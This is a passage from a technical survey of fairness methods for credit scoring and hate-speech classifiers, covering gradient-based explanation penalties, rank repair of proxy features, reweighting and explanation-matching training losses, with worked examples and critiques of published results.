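The first factor on the right is the prediction error, and the second measures how strongly the model responds to the feature. We want to reduce the second factor. But where the model is confident and correct, the error is close to zero, so the penalty is also close to zero, even if the model relies heavily on the feature.

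Suppose the logit rises by 2 for each unit of a flagged feature. Among applicants who repaid, one with a predicted repayment probability of 0.99 contributes $0.01\times2=0.02$ to the penalty, while one with a predicted probability of 0.10 contributes $0.90\times2=1.80$. The second applicant contributes 90 times as much, even though the model relies on the feature equally for both.

This matters less in a linear model, which applies the same weight to everyone, so a penalty that reduces the weight for uncertain cases also reduces it for confident ones. A neural network can respond to a feature strongly for some inputs and weakly for others, so it can keep relying on sex wherever this gives confident and correct predictions.

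"Correct" here means that the prediction agrees with the label in the data. If the labels record past decisions, and past lenders routinely refused women, a model that confidently refuses women has a small error and receives almost no penalty.

Because of the error factor, the same $\alpha$ also penalizes reliance more heavily on some datasets than on others. A well-calibrated model that gives everyone a probability of either 0.95 or 0.05 has an average error of $2\times0.95\times0.05=0.095$, while one that gives everyone 0.7 or 0.3 has an average error of 0.42. For the same $\alpha$ and the same reliance on a feature, the second model's penalty is more than four times as large. A weight of 15 is therefore a milder penalty where the labels are easy to predict, and there is no reason to expect one value to suit nine datasets equally well.

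### The first explanation penalty

The general technique goes back to Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They wanted to stop neural networks from relying on accidental patterns in their training data. For each example, a person can mark the inputs that should not matter, by setting $A_{nd}=1$ if input $d$ is irrelevant to example $n$ and 0 otherwise. Training then adds the penalty

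$$\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{c}\log\hat y_{nc}\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat y_{nc}$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty over deletion because the marks might be wrong. Marking each example separately also allows for features that matter in some cases and not in others, whereas Wang and colleagues penalize a flagged feature for everyone.

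One experiment combined records of iris flowers with records of breast tumors, so that a network could classify each combined example from either half. Across 350 random splits of the data, the network averaged 92 percent accuracy, which fell to 81 percent when the iris measurements were removed from the test data. When the network was penalized in training for using those measurements, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them. Another experiment added gray patches to images of handwritten digits. The patch's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network's accuracy fell to 55 percent on the test images, and the penalty raised it to about the 96 percent reached by a network trained on clean images.

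These results are good evidence that a gradient penalty can change which inputs a network relies on. But Ross and colleagues had two advantages that a lender with a list of flagged features lacks. Each dataset contained a second set of inputs that was enough by itself to predict the label, and the researchers knew exactly which inputs to penalize.

The weight on the penalty is usually chosen to give the best accuracy on held-out data. Ross and colleagues warn against this when the held-out data contain the same misleading pattern, because a model that uses the pattern will then score higher. They recommend raising the weight until the penalty and the cross-entropy loss are about the same size, and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. Credit data with biased labels pose the same problem, since relying on a proxy for race may improve accuracy on the held-out records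 too.

The two penalties also miss reliance on flagged features at different predicted probabilities. With two classes, the sum in the formula above is $\log p+\log(1-p)$, and its gradient is $(1-2p)\,\partial z/\partial x$. This gradient is zero at $p=0.5$, where a small change in a flagged feature can change the decision. The table compares the absolute values of the possible gradients, before any squaring, for someone whose true label is positive and whose logit rises by 2 per unit of the feature.

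| Predicted probability | Gradient of the loss (Wang and colleagues) | Gradient of the summed log-probabilities (Ross and colleagues) | Gradient of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 0.18 |

Penalizing the gradient of the logit itself would avoid both blind spots, because it is 2 in every row.

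### When a small gradient hides a large effect

No choice of gradient solves a further problem. A gradient describes what happens when a feature changes by a tiny amount, and many flagged features never change by tiny amounts. Suppose sex takes the values −1 and 1, and a network contains the function

$$z=-3+6\big[\max(0,\,x+0.5)-\max(0,\,x-0.5)\big].$$

Just two hidden units of the kind Wang and colleagues used can produce a function that is flat up to $x=-0.5$, rises steeply to $x=0.5$ and is then flat again. Its gradient is zero at −1 and 1, the feature's only values in the data, so the penalty is zero for everyone. Yet changing the feature from −1 to 1 raises the logit from −3 to 3 and the predicted probability from about 5 percent to about 95 percent.

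Categories with several values raise the same difficulty. The software codes "relationship" in the Adult data as a whole number, so the gradient shows the effect of moving slightly from "husband" towards whichever value has the next number. Nobody has a value in between, so the model's behavior there affects no one. Ross and colleagues acknowledge more generally that gradients are "first-order" explanations, which can be zero far from the decision boundary.

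Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this loophole did not greatly affect their networks. They computed GPF_FAE with SHAP, which replaces a feature's entire value, so a network whose decision still changed when the feature switched between −1 and 1 would probably have kept a low score. A safer penalty for such features would compare the model's output for each person before and after changing the feature's value, which requires at least one more prediction per person and feature at every step.

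### Identity words in hate speech detection

Researchers have tried similar penalties on text, where the features are words. A hate speech classifier may learn to treat any mention of black people or Muslims as a sign of abuse, and then block harmless posts. Deleting the identity words would make many posts meaningless, so weakening the model's reliance on them is an attractive alternative.

The most systematic test is by Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to recognize toxic comments while penalizing the average attribution of words for race (black and white), gender (female and male) and religion (Christian, Muslim and Jewish). They used two collections of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and excluded comments with slurs, since a slur is fair evidence of abuse. The penalty applies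 to attributions of the prediction, so it does not depend on the true label, as a penalty on the gradient of the loss would.

They compared several attribution methods, including gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, attention (the weights a language model uses to combine information from different words) and occlusion. Occlusion masks the identity words and measures how much the predicted probability changes, so it compares outputs in the way suggested above.

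For each fairness measure, they chose the $\alpha$ that best balanced fairness and accuracy on held-out data. Three of the measures are gaps between groups in accuracy, false-positive rates and false-negative rates. The fourth, individual unfairness, is the average change in the predicted probability when they replace the identity words with those of another group.

The gap between groups in false-negative rate (the share of toxic comments the classifier misses) fell substantially for race, gender and religion. Individual unfairness fell for race, the accuracy gap fell considerably for gender, and all the group gaps fell for religion. Most methods lost little accuracy. Attention and gradient times input gave the most reliable results, and Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues found that the balance of fairness and accuracy was nearly always at least as good as with conventional methods of reducing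 bias. Dimanov and coauthors had reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a similar penalty, but they chose its weight by accuracy alone.

They published exact figures for integrated gradients on race bias in BERT. Each word enters the network as a list of numbers, so it has a list of attributions. The L1 penalty adds up their absolute values, and the L2 penalty takes the square root of the sum of their squares. All figures are in percentage points.

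| Measure | Ordinary BERT | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| Gap in false-positive rates | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
| Gap in false-negative rates | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |

The penalty reduced the largest gap by more than half, and accuracy fell from 79.0 percent by 0.4 to 1.3 points. But the other two gaps grew, even in the models chosen for doing well on them. The gap in false-positive rates is the one that reflects harmless posts about one group being blocked more often, although it was small to begin with. The figures may also contain a copying error, because two different gaps have the same value in the L1 column, and the same thing happens in the L2 column.

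Nobody can list every word that refers to a group, so the researchers also tested an incomplete list. They penalized only five pronouns ("he", "his", "him", "she" and "her") but measured gender bias with the full list of 222 words per gender. Bias fell almost as much as when they penalized the full list, and the model kept more of its accuracy. This is encouraging, but the omitted words were still explicit references to gender, so the experiment did not test subtler proxies, such as dialect.

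Combining the penalty with changes to the training data reduced individual unfairness further. For race, a penalty on gradient times input alone reduced it to 1.47. Adding copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped reduced it to 0.55, and using both methods reduced it to 0.001. But the researchers did not publish accuracy or the gaps between groups for the combinations. Swapping words alone had increased the gap in false-negative rates for race from 10.0 to 18.5 points, so near-zero individual unfairness is not enough to recommend the combination.

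### When the identity word is evidence

Hate speech is abuse aimed at a group, so the word that names the group is part of the evidence. "I can't stand Mondays" and "I can't stand women" differ only in their last word, and a classifier with no attribution on "women" would treat the two sentences alike. Fair treatment requires the classifier to give "women" and "men" similar weight in similar sentences, but the penalty reduces the weight of both.

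Another approach is to train the model to attend to the words that people consider good evidence. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, used 20,148 English posts in which annotators had marked the words that justified their labels. They trained BERT with a penalty on the difference between its attention and these marks. The overlap between the model's most-attended words and the annotators' choices rose from 0.130 with ordinary BERT to 0.539, and accuracy was about the same.

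The effect on fairness was mixed across three measures, all of them AUCs, where higher is better. The score for telling hateful or offensive posts about identity groups from normal posts about them fell from 0.762 to 0.714. The score for telling normal posts that mention a group from toxic posts that don't, which tests for false alarms, rose slightly from 0.709 to 0.718. The score for telling toxic posts that mention a group from normal posts that don't, which tests for misses, rose from 0.757 to 0.835. One possible reason is that annotators often mark the identity word itself, which would help the model catch attacks on a group without teaching it when a mention is harmless. The penalty also covered only one of BERT's 144 attention heads (the components that compute attention), so the rest of the network could still use other words.

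Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, used the same posts. They trained RoBERTa to predict the annotators' marks and to make its internal representation less informative about which group a post concerned. Its accuracy was 8.9 points higher than BERT's, and its explanations matched the annotators' marks more evenly across eight groups. Reducing bias in the predictions alone did not close the gap between groups in the explanations. But their measure concerns how convincing the explanations look to people, so a small gap doesn't mean that the model treats the groups alike.

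Large language models still respond to identity words in this way. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports tests of four models on hateful sentences in which only the identity word changed. The change reversed the verdict for 10.5 percent of the sentence templates with Hy4, 6.2 percent with DeepSeek, 2.2 percent with GLM and 0.9 percent with MiniMax. Most clearly, models missed more hate aimed at women, by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 and 4.4 for DeepSeek. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues tried their penalty only on BERT and RoBERTa, which are far smaller. To correct misses like these, a model would have to treat "women" as stronger evidence of hate, but a penalty on all identity words pushes it to treat the word as weaker evidence.

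## Altering the data behind flagged features

Deleting a flagged feature removes all of its predictive value, and penalizing its use removes some. A lender can instead keep the feature and change its values, or give some training examples more weight than others. The aim is to hide which group people belong to while keeping whatever else the feature reveals, such as their ability to repay.

### Repairing a feature by rank

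Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, replace each value according to its rank within the person's own group. A woman who earns more than 80 percent of women gets the same new income as a man who earns more than 80 percent of men. Let $F_s(x)$ be the share of group $s$ with a value of at most $x$, and let $F_s^{-1}(u)$ be the value at rank $u$ in that group. The repaired value is

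$$\bar x=\operatorname*{median}_{r}\;F_r^{-1}\big(F_s(x)\big),$$

where $r$ runs over all the groups. With two groups, this is the midpoint between their values at the same rank. The table shows the repair for five people per group, with invented incomes in thousands of dollars.

| Rank in group | A's income | B's income | Full repair, both groups | Half repair, A | Half repair, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
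| 1 | 30 | 20 | 25 | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 40 | 26 | 33 | 36.5 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 50 | 40 | 45 | 47.5 | 42.5 |
| 4 | 60 | 44 | 52 | 56 | 48 |
| 5 | 90 | 60 | 75 | 82.5 | 67.5 |

After a full repair, income alone no longer reveals anyone's group. People keep their income rank within their group, so a model can still favor higher earners in both groups.

A partial repair moves each value only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way:

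$$\bar x_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,x+\lambda\,\bar x.$$

*TabFairGAN* (2021) gives an equivalent formula. At $\lambda=0.5$, the gap between the groups halves at every rank. Feldman and colleagues also tried a version that moves people by ranks instead of amounts. This version can reverse the order of two people in the same group, but it performed about equally well.

### People with the same income

The repair can give people with the same income different repaired incomes, depending on their group. In the table, a member of group A who earns 40,000 dollars gets a repaired income of 33,000, while a member of group B with the same income gets 45,000. If a model adds half a point per 1,000 dollars, as in the earlier credit example, the member of group B scores 6 points higher. An auditor who matched these two people on their real incomes would find a difference in attributions that did not exist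 before the repair, while an auditor who matched people on repaired incomes would find none. GPF_FAE can therefore depend on which version of the data the auditor uses for matching.

Whether the different treatment is unfair depends on why the groups' values differ. Feldman and colleagues illustrate the repair with invented test scores that average 550 for women and 400 for men. A woman with 750 and a man with 500, who rank equally within their groups, both receive a repaired score of 625. If the test underestimates men's ability, a man's rank among men may be a better guide to his ability than his score. But a person's ability to repay a loan depends on their actual income, whatever its rank within their group. Repair removes both measurement bias and real differences like these.

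The repair also requires knowing every new applicant's group. Feldman and colleagues withhold the protected attribute from the model but use it to compute the repaired values. They note that similar selection practices had come under legal scrutiny in the US. As an alternative, they mention ranking people within groups defined by some other attribute. Texas, for example, admitted the top tenth of every high school class to its state university, because the high school a student attends correlates with race.

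### The guarantee and the cost

Feldman and colleagues wanted models to meet the 80 percent rule, a US guideline under which the selection rate of the disadvantaged group should be at least 80 percent of the other group's. They prove that a model cannot break the rule if its inputs reveal too little about which group a person belongs to.

For example, a lender that approves 40 percent of group B and 50 percent of group A just meets the rule. Suppose someone guesses that every approved applicant is in A and every refused applicant is in B. They are wrong about 40 percent of B and 50 percent of A, so their average error is 0.45. If the lender still approved 40 percent of B but more than 50 percent of A, it would break the rule, and the average error would fall below 0.45. So if no method can guess the group from the inputs with an average error below 0.45, no model that approves 40 percent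 of B can break the rule. In general, the threshold is $\tfrac12-\beta/8$, where $\beta$ is the disadvantaged group's approval rate.

They measured how much accuracy the repair lost using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, a full repair reduced balanced accuracy from about 74 to 72 percent. On German credit, where they compared people on either side of age 25, it fell from about 72 to 50 percent, no better than chance. Both datasets failed the 80 percent rule before the repair and passed afterwards.

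The Adult result probably understates the loss from repair. The method needs values it can order, so Feldman and colleagues first deleted every feature without a natural order. On Adult, that would include "relationship", the obvious proxy for sex. The 2-point loss therefore does not include any loss from dealing with the strongest proxy.

### Features that reveal the group together

Feldman and colleagues repair each feature separately, which can leave combinations that reveal the group. Suppose income and debt can each be low or high. In group A, half the people have low income and low debt, and half have high income and high debt. In group B, half have low income and high debt, and half have high income and low debt. Each feature has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair changes nothing, but the two features together still identify each person's group.

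*Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) describes an approach that adjusts any number of features through a chain of models, each conditional on others. In this example, repairing debt separately among low earners and among high earners would hide group membership, but it would also give everyone the same debt, making the feature useless. When only the combination of features reveals group membership, hiding it can remove a lot of legitimate information.

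### Scoring a feature's most revealing value

Rank repair changes a whole distribution, even if only a few of the feature's values reveal the group. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, instead looks for the single most revealing value or range of values. If $Z=1$ means membership of a particular group, the feature's proxy capacity is

$$\kappa=\max_R P(Z=1\mid X\in R).$$

Here $R$ is a category or, for a numeric feature in Sharma's experiments, a tenth of the data. A feature counts as a proxy if $\kappa$ reaches a threshold $T$ that depends on the group's share of the population, $\pi$:

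$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}.$$

The lender chooses $B$, the number of times more common a value must be among group members than among everyone else. With $B=19$, the threshold is 0.95 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.37 for one that makes up 3 percent. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would require $B$ to be about 614 for the smaller group, so the test would rarely flag a proxy for it.

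Looking for the maximum can reveal proxies that are missed when averaging. In one simulated feature, members of the group were concentrated in a single range of values. The feature's correlation with group membership was 0.02, but its proxy capacity was 0.78. On the Adult dataset, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female.

The score is calculated without a model or explanations, so it doesn't measure whether a model relies on the feature. Calculating it requires each person's group, which US lenders rarely observe and usually estimate, for instance from surnames and addresses. These estimates tend to understate the capacity of a strong proxy, so Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate. This correction fails if the feature was used to estimate the group, as a zip code may be.

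### Adjusting a proxy without using the group

Sharma then adds a correction to the proxy, computed from the person's other features:

$$x_{\text{adj}}=x+g(\text{other features}).$$

A neural network or a set of decision trees learns $g$ by minimizing

$$\tilde\kappa^2+\lambda_c\cdot\text{average of }g^2.$$

Here $\tilde\kappa$ is a smooth version of the proxy capacity, which allows training by gradients, and $\lambda_c$ limits the size of the corrections. Learning $g$ requires data on people's groups, but applying it to a new applicant does not, which is a practical advantage over rank repair.

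In simulations with $B=19$, every proxy passed the test after adjustment. When the proxies were highly predictive, adjusting them kept 68 to 90 percent of the accuracy that deleting them would have lost.

Sharma also used 2018 census data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The feature was education, and the group was people who gave their race as "some other race alone". They made up 11.7 percent of the data but 29.4 percent of people without a high school diploma. The table compares adjustment with adding random noise. Accuracy is the gain over deleting the feature, measured in AUC, which measures ranking accuracy.

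| Version of the education feature | Proxy capacity | Gain in AUC over deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.294 | 0.0102 |
| Moderate noise | 0.256 | 0.0011 |
| Heavy noise | 0.149 | −0.0004 |
| Neural network adjustment, $\lambda_c=0.05$ | 0.161 | 0.0079 |
| Neural network adjustment, $\lambda_c=0.001$ | 0.140 | 0.0052 |

Education counted as a proxy only because Sharma set $B$ to 3 here, which put the threshold at 0.28. With $B$ set to 19, as in the simulations, the threshold would have been 0.72. Education is also relevant to income, so the adjustment weakens a legitimate distinction as well as information about race.

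A more serious problem is that the adjustment may not remove any information. The correction is a fixed function of the other features, which the final model also receives. A flexible enough model could compute the correction, subtract it and recover the original value exactly. A model cannot subtract random noise this way, which may be why noise reduced accuracy so much more. Sharma acknowledges that the method addresses features one at a time, and that several features together can still reveal the group.

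The experiments measured proxy capacity and accuracy, so they do not show whether the final decisions or the reasoning behind them became fairer. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the method.

### Choosing the values to change by attribution

Neither rank repair nor Sharma's adjustment uses explanations. Bian (2025), in *FairSHAP*, uses Shapley values to pick individual entries in the training data. The method begins with a quantity called discriminative risk, which is how much a person's prediction changes when only the protected attribute changes:

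$$DR(x)=\big|f(x,s_1)-f(x,s_2)\big|.$$

It then works as follows:

1. Train a model on the original data.
2. Match each person with the most similar person in the other group who has the same label.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the two people's discriminative risks among their features.
4. Wherever a feature's share is at least 0.05, replace the person's value with the partner's.
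5. Train a new model on the altered data.

Suppose that changing a woman's recorded sex would change her predicted probability by 0.20, and changing the recorded sex of the man matched with her would change his by 0.08. Working hours account for 0.09 of the 0.12 difference, and education for 0.03. FairSHAP then replaces the woman's working hours with the man's and leaves her education unchanged. After this, changing her recorded sex would change her predicted probability by about 0.11.

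Bian proves that each replacement lowers the risk by at least 0.05, apart from a term for interactions between features. But the proof applies to the original model, and the method's last step trains a new one. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments, which used boosted decision trees. The table shows the demographic parity gap on test data.

| Dataset and protected attribute | No change | Attribute deleted | Rank repair | FairSHAP |
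|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, sex | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.095 | 0.030 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.155 | 0.108 | 0.116 | 0.133 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.144 | 0.207 | 0.136 | 0.134 |
| Adult, sex | 0.181 | 0.177 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adult, race | 0.103 | 0.097 | 0.070 | 0.085 |
| Default, sex | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

FairSHAP narrowed the gap in every row while changing at most 1.6 percent of training data entries, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.9 points. But deleting the protected attribute worked better in two rows, and several of the differences are small compared with the variation between test samples. The reduction for sex on Adult is among the more convincing.

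The comparison is probably unfair to rank repair. Discriminative risk was above zero after the repair, so the models must still have had the protected attribute as an input. A model given both the repaired income and the group can undo the repair. In the earlier example, a repaired income of 45,000 dollars corresponds to an original income of 50,000 in group A and 40,000 in group B. Feldman and colleagues removed the protected attribute before training because they did not want a model that depended on it. In Bian's experiments, the repair increased discriminative risk on German credit, COMPAS and Adult, as one would expect if the models had learned to use the attribute to undo the repair.

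Bian also ran a control of the kind missing from the deletion experiments, replacing randomly chosen entries with the matched partners' values and making about as many changes as FairSHAP. For sex on Adult, this left the gap at 0.182, compared with 0.156 for FairSHAP, so the choice of entries mattered. But the random replacements reduced discriminative risk almost as much, to 0.028 compared with 0.027.

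FairSHAP has a limitation that matters for lenders. If a model does not take the protected attribute as an input, its discriminative risk is zero for everyone, so FairSHAP changes nothing, however heavily the model relies on proxies.

### Making the explanations match

Popoola and Sheppard describe a 2024 method by Wang and Wu that reconstructs the data until both groups' attributions have nearly the same distribution:

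$$W\big(\{\phi(x):x\in\text{group 1}\},\{\phi(x):x\in\text{group 2}\}\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

The Wasserstein distance $W$ measures how far one group's attributions would have to move to match the other's. Wang and Wu call such a match equalized explainability.

In a linear model with independent features, attributions can match across whole groups only if the features match too, so the condition requires much the same thing as repairing every feature the model uses. It is stricter in one respect, because it compares all the attributions together and so covers combinations that reveal group membership. But like rank repair, it would remove a real difference in income between groups.

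According to Popoola and Sheppard, the method modifies the training data without retraining the model. Changing the training data can't affect a model that is already trained, so the reconstructed data would have to be used either as inputs to that model or to train a new one. Their survey does not specify which, and it gives no figures for the method's effect.

### Changing the weight of training examples

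Instead of changing anyone's data, a lender can make some training examples count more. Feldman and colleagues cite earlier work by Calders and coauthors that adjusted such weights to achieve fairness. To apply the idea to a flagged feature, one can give each person in group $s$ with value $x$ the weight

$$w(s,x)=\frac{P(s)\,P(x)}{P(s,x)},$$

which makes the feature independent of the group in the weighted data. Suppose the groups are equally large, and 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B live in the north of town. Northerners in A then get a weight of 0.75 and southerners in A a weight of 2. In B, northerners get 1.5 and southerners about 0.67. In the weighted data, 60 percent of each group live in the north.

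Weighting helps if area predicts past decisions only because it stands in for the group. Suppose past lenders favored group A wherever its members lived. A model without access to the group would learn to score northerners higher, because more of them are in A. Weighting removes the link between area and group, so a model trained on the weighted data wouldn't learn this pattern. But if northerners in both groups really do repay more often, the model will still score them higher, and group A will still benefit, because the weights don't change where new applicants live. Weighting also can't balance a value that occurs in only one group, such as "husband" in the Adult dataset, which applies to no women.

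A related method in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* adds or removes whole records to block the protected attribute's influence through features that should not matter. Adding a copy of a record has the same effect as doubling its weight. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver (2023), whom Bian cites, also set weights with Shapley values, but they compute the values for training examples instead of features.

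### Altering inputs without retraining

A lender that cannot retrain its model could alter the model's inputs instead. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) describes a method that randomly changes the inputs of people in the worse-off group until the gap between the groups narrows, and tests it on the Adult and COMPAS datasets. The paper notes that this may be impractical for loans, because a refused applicant could keep applying until the random changes produced an approval. A lender could prevent this by reusing an applicant's random changes whenever they reapply, but two people with identical finances could still get different decisions by chance.

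## Making whole explanations match during training

Most of the fixes so far act on a list of flagged features, which can be the wrong remedy. If a model multiplies income by 0.5 for northerners and by 0.3 for southerners, deletion and the explanation penalty both reduce its use of income for everybody. Training can instead skip the flagging and penalize the difference between explanations, summed over all features. In this example, this penalty can push 0.5 and 0.3 towards each other instead of towards zero.

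Researchers were at first wary of making explanations match. *Fairness and Explainability* (2022) calls the link between bias and differences in explanations controversial, because explanations naturally vary and judging the differences takes expert knowledge. It instead equalizes the quality of the two groups' explanations, measured by how well they account for the model's predictions. Later methods penalize differences in the attributions themselves, but they differ in whose attributions they compare.

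### Matching the gradients of similar people

In their 2025 follow-up, Wang and colleagues set out to train networks that score well on GPF_FAE from the start. They couldn't put the score in the loss because a p-value has no gradient and SHAP is too slow to run at every training step, so they replaced SHAP with plain gradients and the permutation test with a simple distance.

Before training, they match everyone in the training data with the most similar person in the other group. The penalty is the average distance between partners' explanations:

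$$\mathcal L_{GPF}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\|e_1^{(i)}-e_2^{(i)}\big\|_1.$$

Here $k$ is the number of pairs, and $e_1^{(i)}$ and $e_2^{(i)}$ list the gradients of the model's output with respect to each feature for the two partners in pair $i$. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over all features. At each of 300 training steps, the software computes these gradients, adds $0.5\,\mathcal L_{GPF}$ to the cross-entropy loss and updates the parameters.

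The table compares the resulting networks with ordinary ones, with results averaged over ten runs. Wang and colleagues had resampled the Bank, Default and KDD datasets to widen the gap in their labels.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalized | GPF_FAE, ordinary | GPF_FAE, penalized | DP, ordinary | DP, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.1% | 84.0% | 0.013 | 0.747 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
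| Bank | 86.2% | 83.0% | 0.002 | 0.993 | 0.150 | 0.069 |
| COMPAS | 68.1% | 68.3% | 0.619 | 0.982 | 0.239 | 0.261 |
| Default | 79.7% | 79.5% | 0.000 | 0.938 | 0.126 | 0.058 |
| KDD | 94.0% | 92.8% | 0.000 | 0.952 | 0.104 | 0.026 |
| LSAT | 89.9% | 89.5% | 0.422 | 0.808 | 0.201 | 0.063 |
| Synthetic | 88.6% | 87.2% | 0.049 | 1.000 | 0.336 | 0.222 |
| Average | 84.4% | 83.5% | 0.158 | 0.917 | 0.191 | 0.122 |

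Training took 8.60 seconds on average instead of 4.16. The researchers trained with gradient-based explanations and tested with SHAP, so the better scores don't come only from optimizing the test measure. The SHAP values of the protected attribute also fell almost to zero on every dataset. But the demographic parity gap widened on COMPAS. Wang and colleagues attribute the gaps that remain in procedurally fair models to bias in the data.

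They did not tune the penalty's weight for each dataset. Raising it from 0.5 to 3 on Adult increased the score to 0.887 and cut the gap to 0.055, but they did not report the accuracy at that weight.

A penalty based on plain gradients can miss unfair treatment. In a linear model, the gradient with respect to a feature is the feature's weight, which is the same for everyone, so the penalty is zero even if the model takes five points off every woman's score. If we use gradients of the predicted probability $p$ instead of the score, each weight is multiplied by $p(1-p)$, so partners with different probabilities usually get different gradients. But $p(1-p)$ is the same for 0.38 and 0.62. If two partners differ only in sex and get these two probabilities, the lender refuses one and approves the other, yet the penalty is still zero.

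The SHAP results suggest that the trained networks did not use this loophole. Integrated gradients with the same baseline for both partners would close it, because that method multiplies the gradient by the feature's distance from the baseline.

### Flipping the protected attribute

Real partners always differ in more than their group. Germino, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Difference*, avoid this by comparing each person with an artificial copy who differs only in the protected attribute $A$:

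$$EDiff=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\phi(x_i\mid A=0)-\phi(x_i\mid A=1)\big\|_1.$$

Here $n$ is the number of people and $\phi$ lists a person's SHAP values. We treat area as the protected attribute in the model that weighs income differently in the north and the south. Moving an applicant with an income of 60 from north to south changes the income attribution from 4.6 to 3.6 and the area attribution from 4.4 to −6.6, so this applicant's explanation difference is 12.

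Germino and colleagues train a network on the sum of three equally weighted losses, which are EDiff, the demographic parity gap and a loss that rewards a high F1 score. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct (precision) with the share of actual positives that the model finds (recall). They estimate SHAP values with FastSHAP, a second network that produces all of a person's attributions in one pass, and update it alongside the main network. To save more time, they compute explanations for only 5 percent of people during the first quarter of training, then 10, 20 and 50 percent during the later quarters. On Adult, this schedule cut the time to fit one network from 5.51 to 0.90 seconds. A network trained only for F1 took 0.09 seconds.

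They compared nine methods on nine datasets, with ten random splits of each dataset, and reported each method's average rank, where 1 is best. The table shows five of the methods.

| Method | F1 | Demographic parity | GPF_FAE | EDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 loss only | 2.06 | 6.59 | 4.72 | 6.05 |
| EDiff loss only | 7.86 | 3.67 | 6.53 | 2.49 |
| All three losses, reduced samples | 4.11 | 3.91 | 4.15 | 3.15 |
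| Rank repair | 2.29 | 6.50 | 4.74 | 5.12 |
| Training under an outcome constraint | 5.09 | 3.91 | 4.57 | 6.96 |

Germino and colleagues then asked which method would be best for users who weight F1, demographic parity and EDiff differently. Their three-loss network was best for 59 percent of the possible weightings, followed by rank repair with 17 percent. But their loss includes EDiff, which no competing method tried to reduce. GPF_FAE is a fairer test because it was in no method's loss, and on that measure the three-loss network ranked only about half a place above the network trained for F1 alone.

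The network trained on EDiff alone had the worst F1 rank of all nine. This isn't surprising, because a model that gives everyone the same prediction has nothing to explain, and so no differences in explanation. Every method in this section rewards uniform predictions to some degree. In the LSAT data, Germino and colleagues counted about eight students who passed the bar for each one who failed, so a model that predicts everyone will pass is 89.0 percent accurate and has no demographic parity gap. Wang and colleagues' penalized network was 89.5 percent accurate, compared with 89.9 percent for the ordinary one, so part of its fairness may have come from predicting that nearly everyone would pass.

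A more basic limitation follows from how SHAP attributions add up. A person's attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, so the differences between the attributions for two versions of a person must total at least the difference between their predictions. If EDiff is zero, changing the protected attribute changes nobody's prediction, so the model doesn't use it for these people. Deleting the attribute achieves the same thing immediately, and neither approach addresses proxies. Germino and colleagues didn't include deletion among the methods they compared.

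EDiff is more useful alongside the demographic parity loss, because it discourages the network from closing an outcome gap by penalizing people for belonging to the advantaged group. In one trial on the law school data, a competing method reached a demographic parity gap of 0.0003 with an EDiff of 0.43, partly by giving men lower scores for being men. The three-loss network had a gap of 0.0027 and an EDiff of 0.03. Germino and colleagues say they aim for the smallest difference in treatment that still achieves fair results.

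In their paper on loan reasoning, Popoola and Sheppard object that flipping an attribute can produce records that match almost no real people. In the Adult dataset, for example, changing a husband's recorded sex produces a female husband. A network is trained on almost no such records, so its explanations for them may be arbitrary.

### Explaining one person against two group averages

In March 2026, Popoola and Sheppard proposed a method that needs neither matched nor artificial people. Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG) explains each person twice, using integrated gradients with two different baselines. For an applicant who repaid, one baseline is the average repayer in group 0 and the other is the average repayer in group 1. The penalty for a person $x$ with true label $y$ is proportional to the distance between the two explanations:

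$$V(x;y)\propto\big\|\widetilde{IG}(x;b_{y,0})-\widetilde{IG}(x;b_{y,1})\big\|_2.$$

Here $b_{y,g}$ is the average person with label $y$ in group $g$. The tilde means that each list of attributions is rescaled to the same length, so only the relative importance of the features counts.

At every step, the software gradually updates the four averages using the current batch of training data and computes both explanations for everyone in the batch. It treats the averages as fixed when adjusting the network, so that training can't lower the penalty by moving the baselines. The full system, FairX, adds this penalty and a penalty on the equalized odds gap to the cross-entropy loss. Integrated gradients needs 8 to 16 steps along each path, so training takes roughly 8 to 16 times as long as usual.

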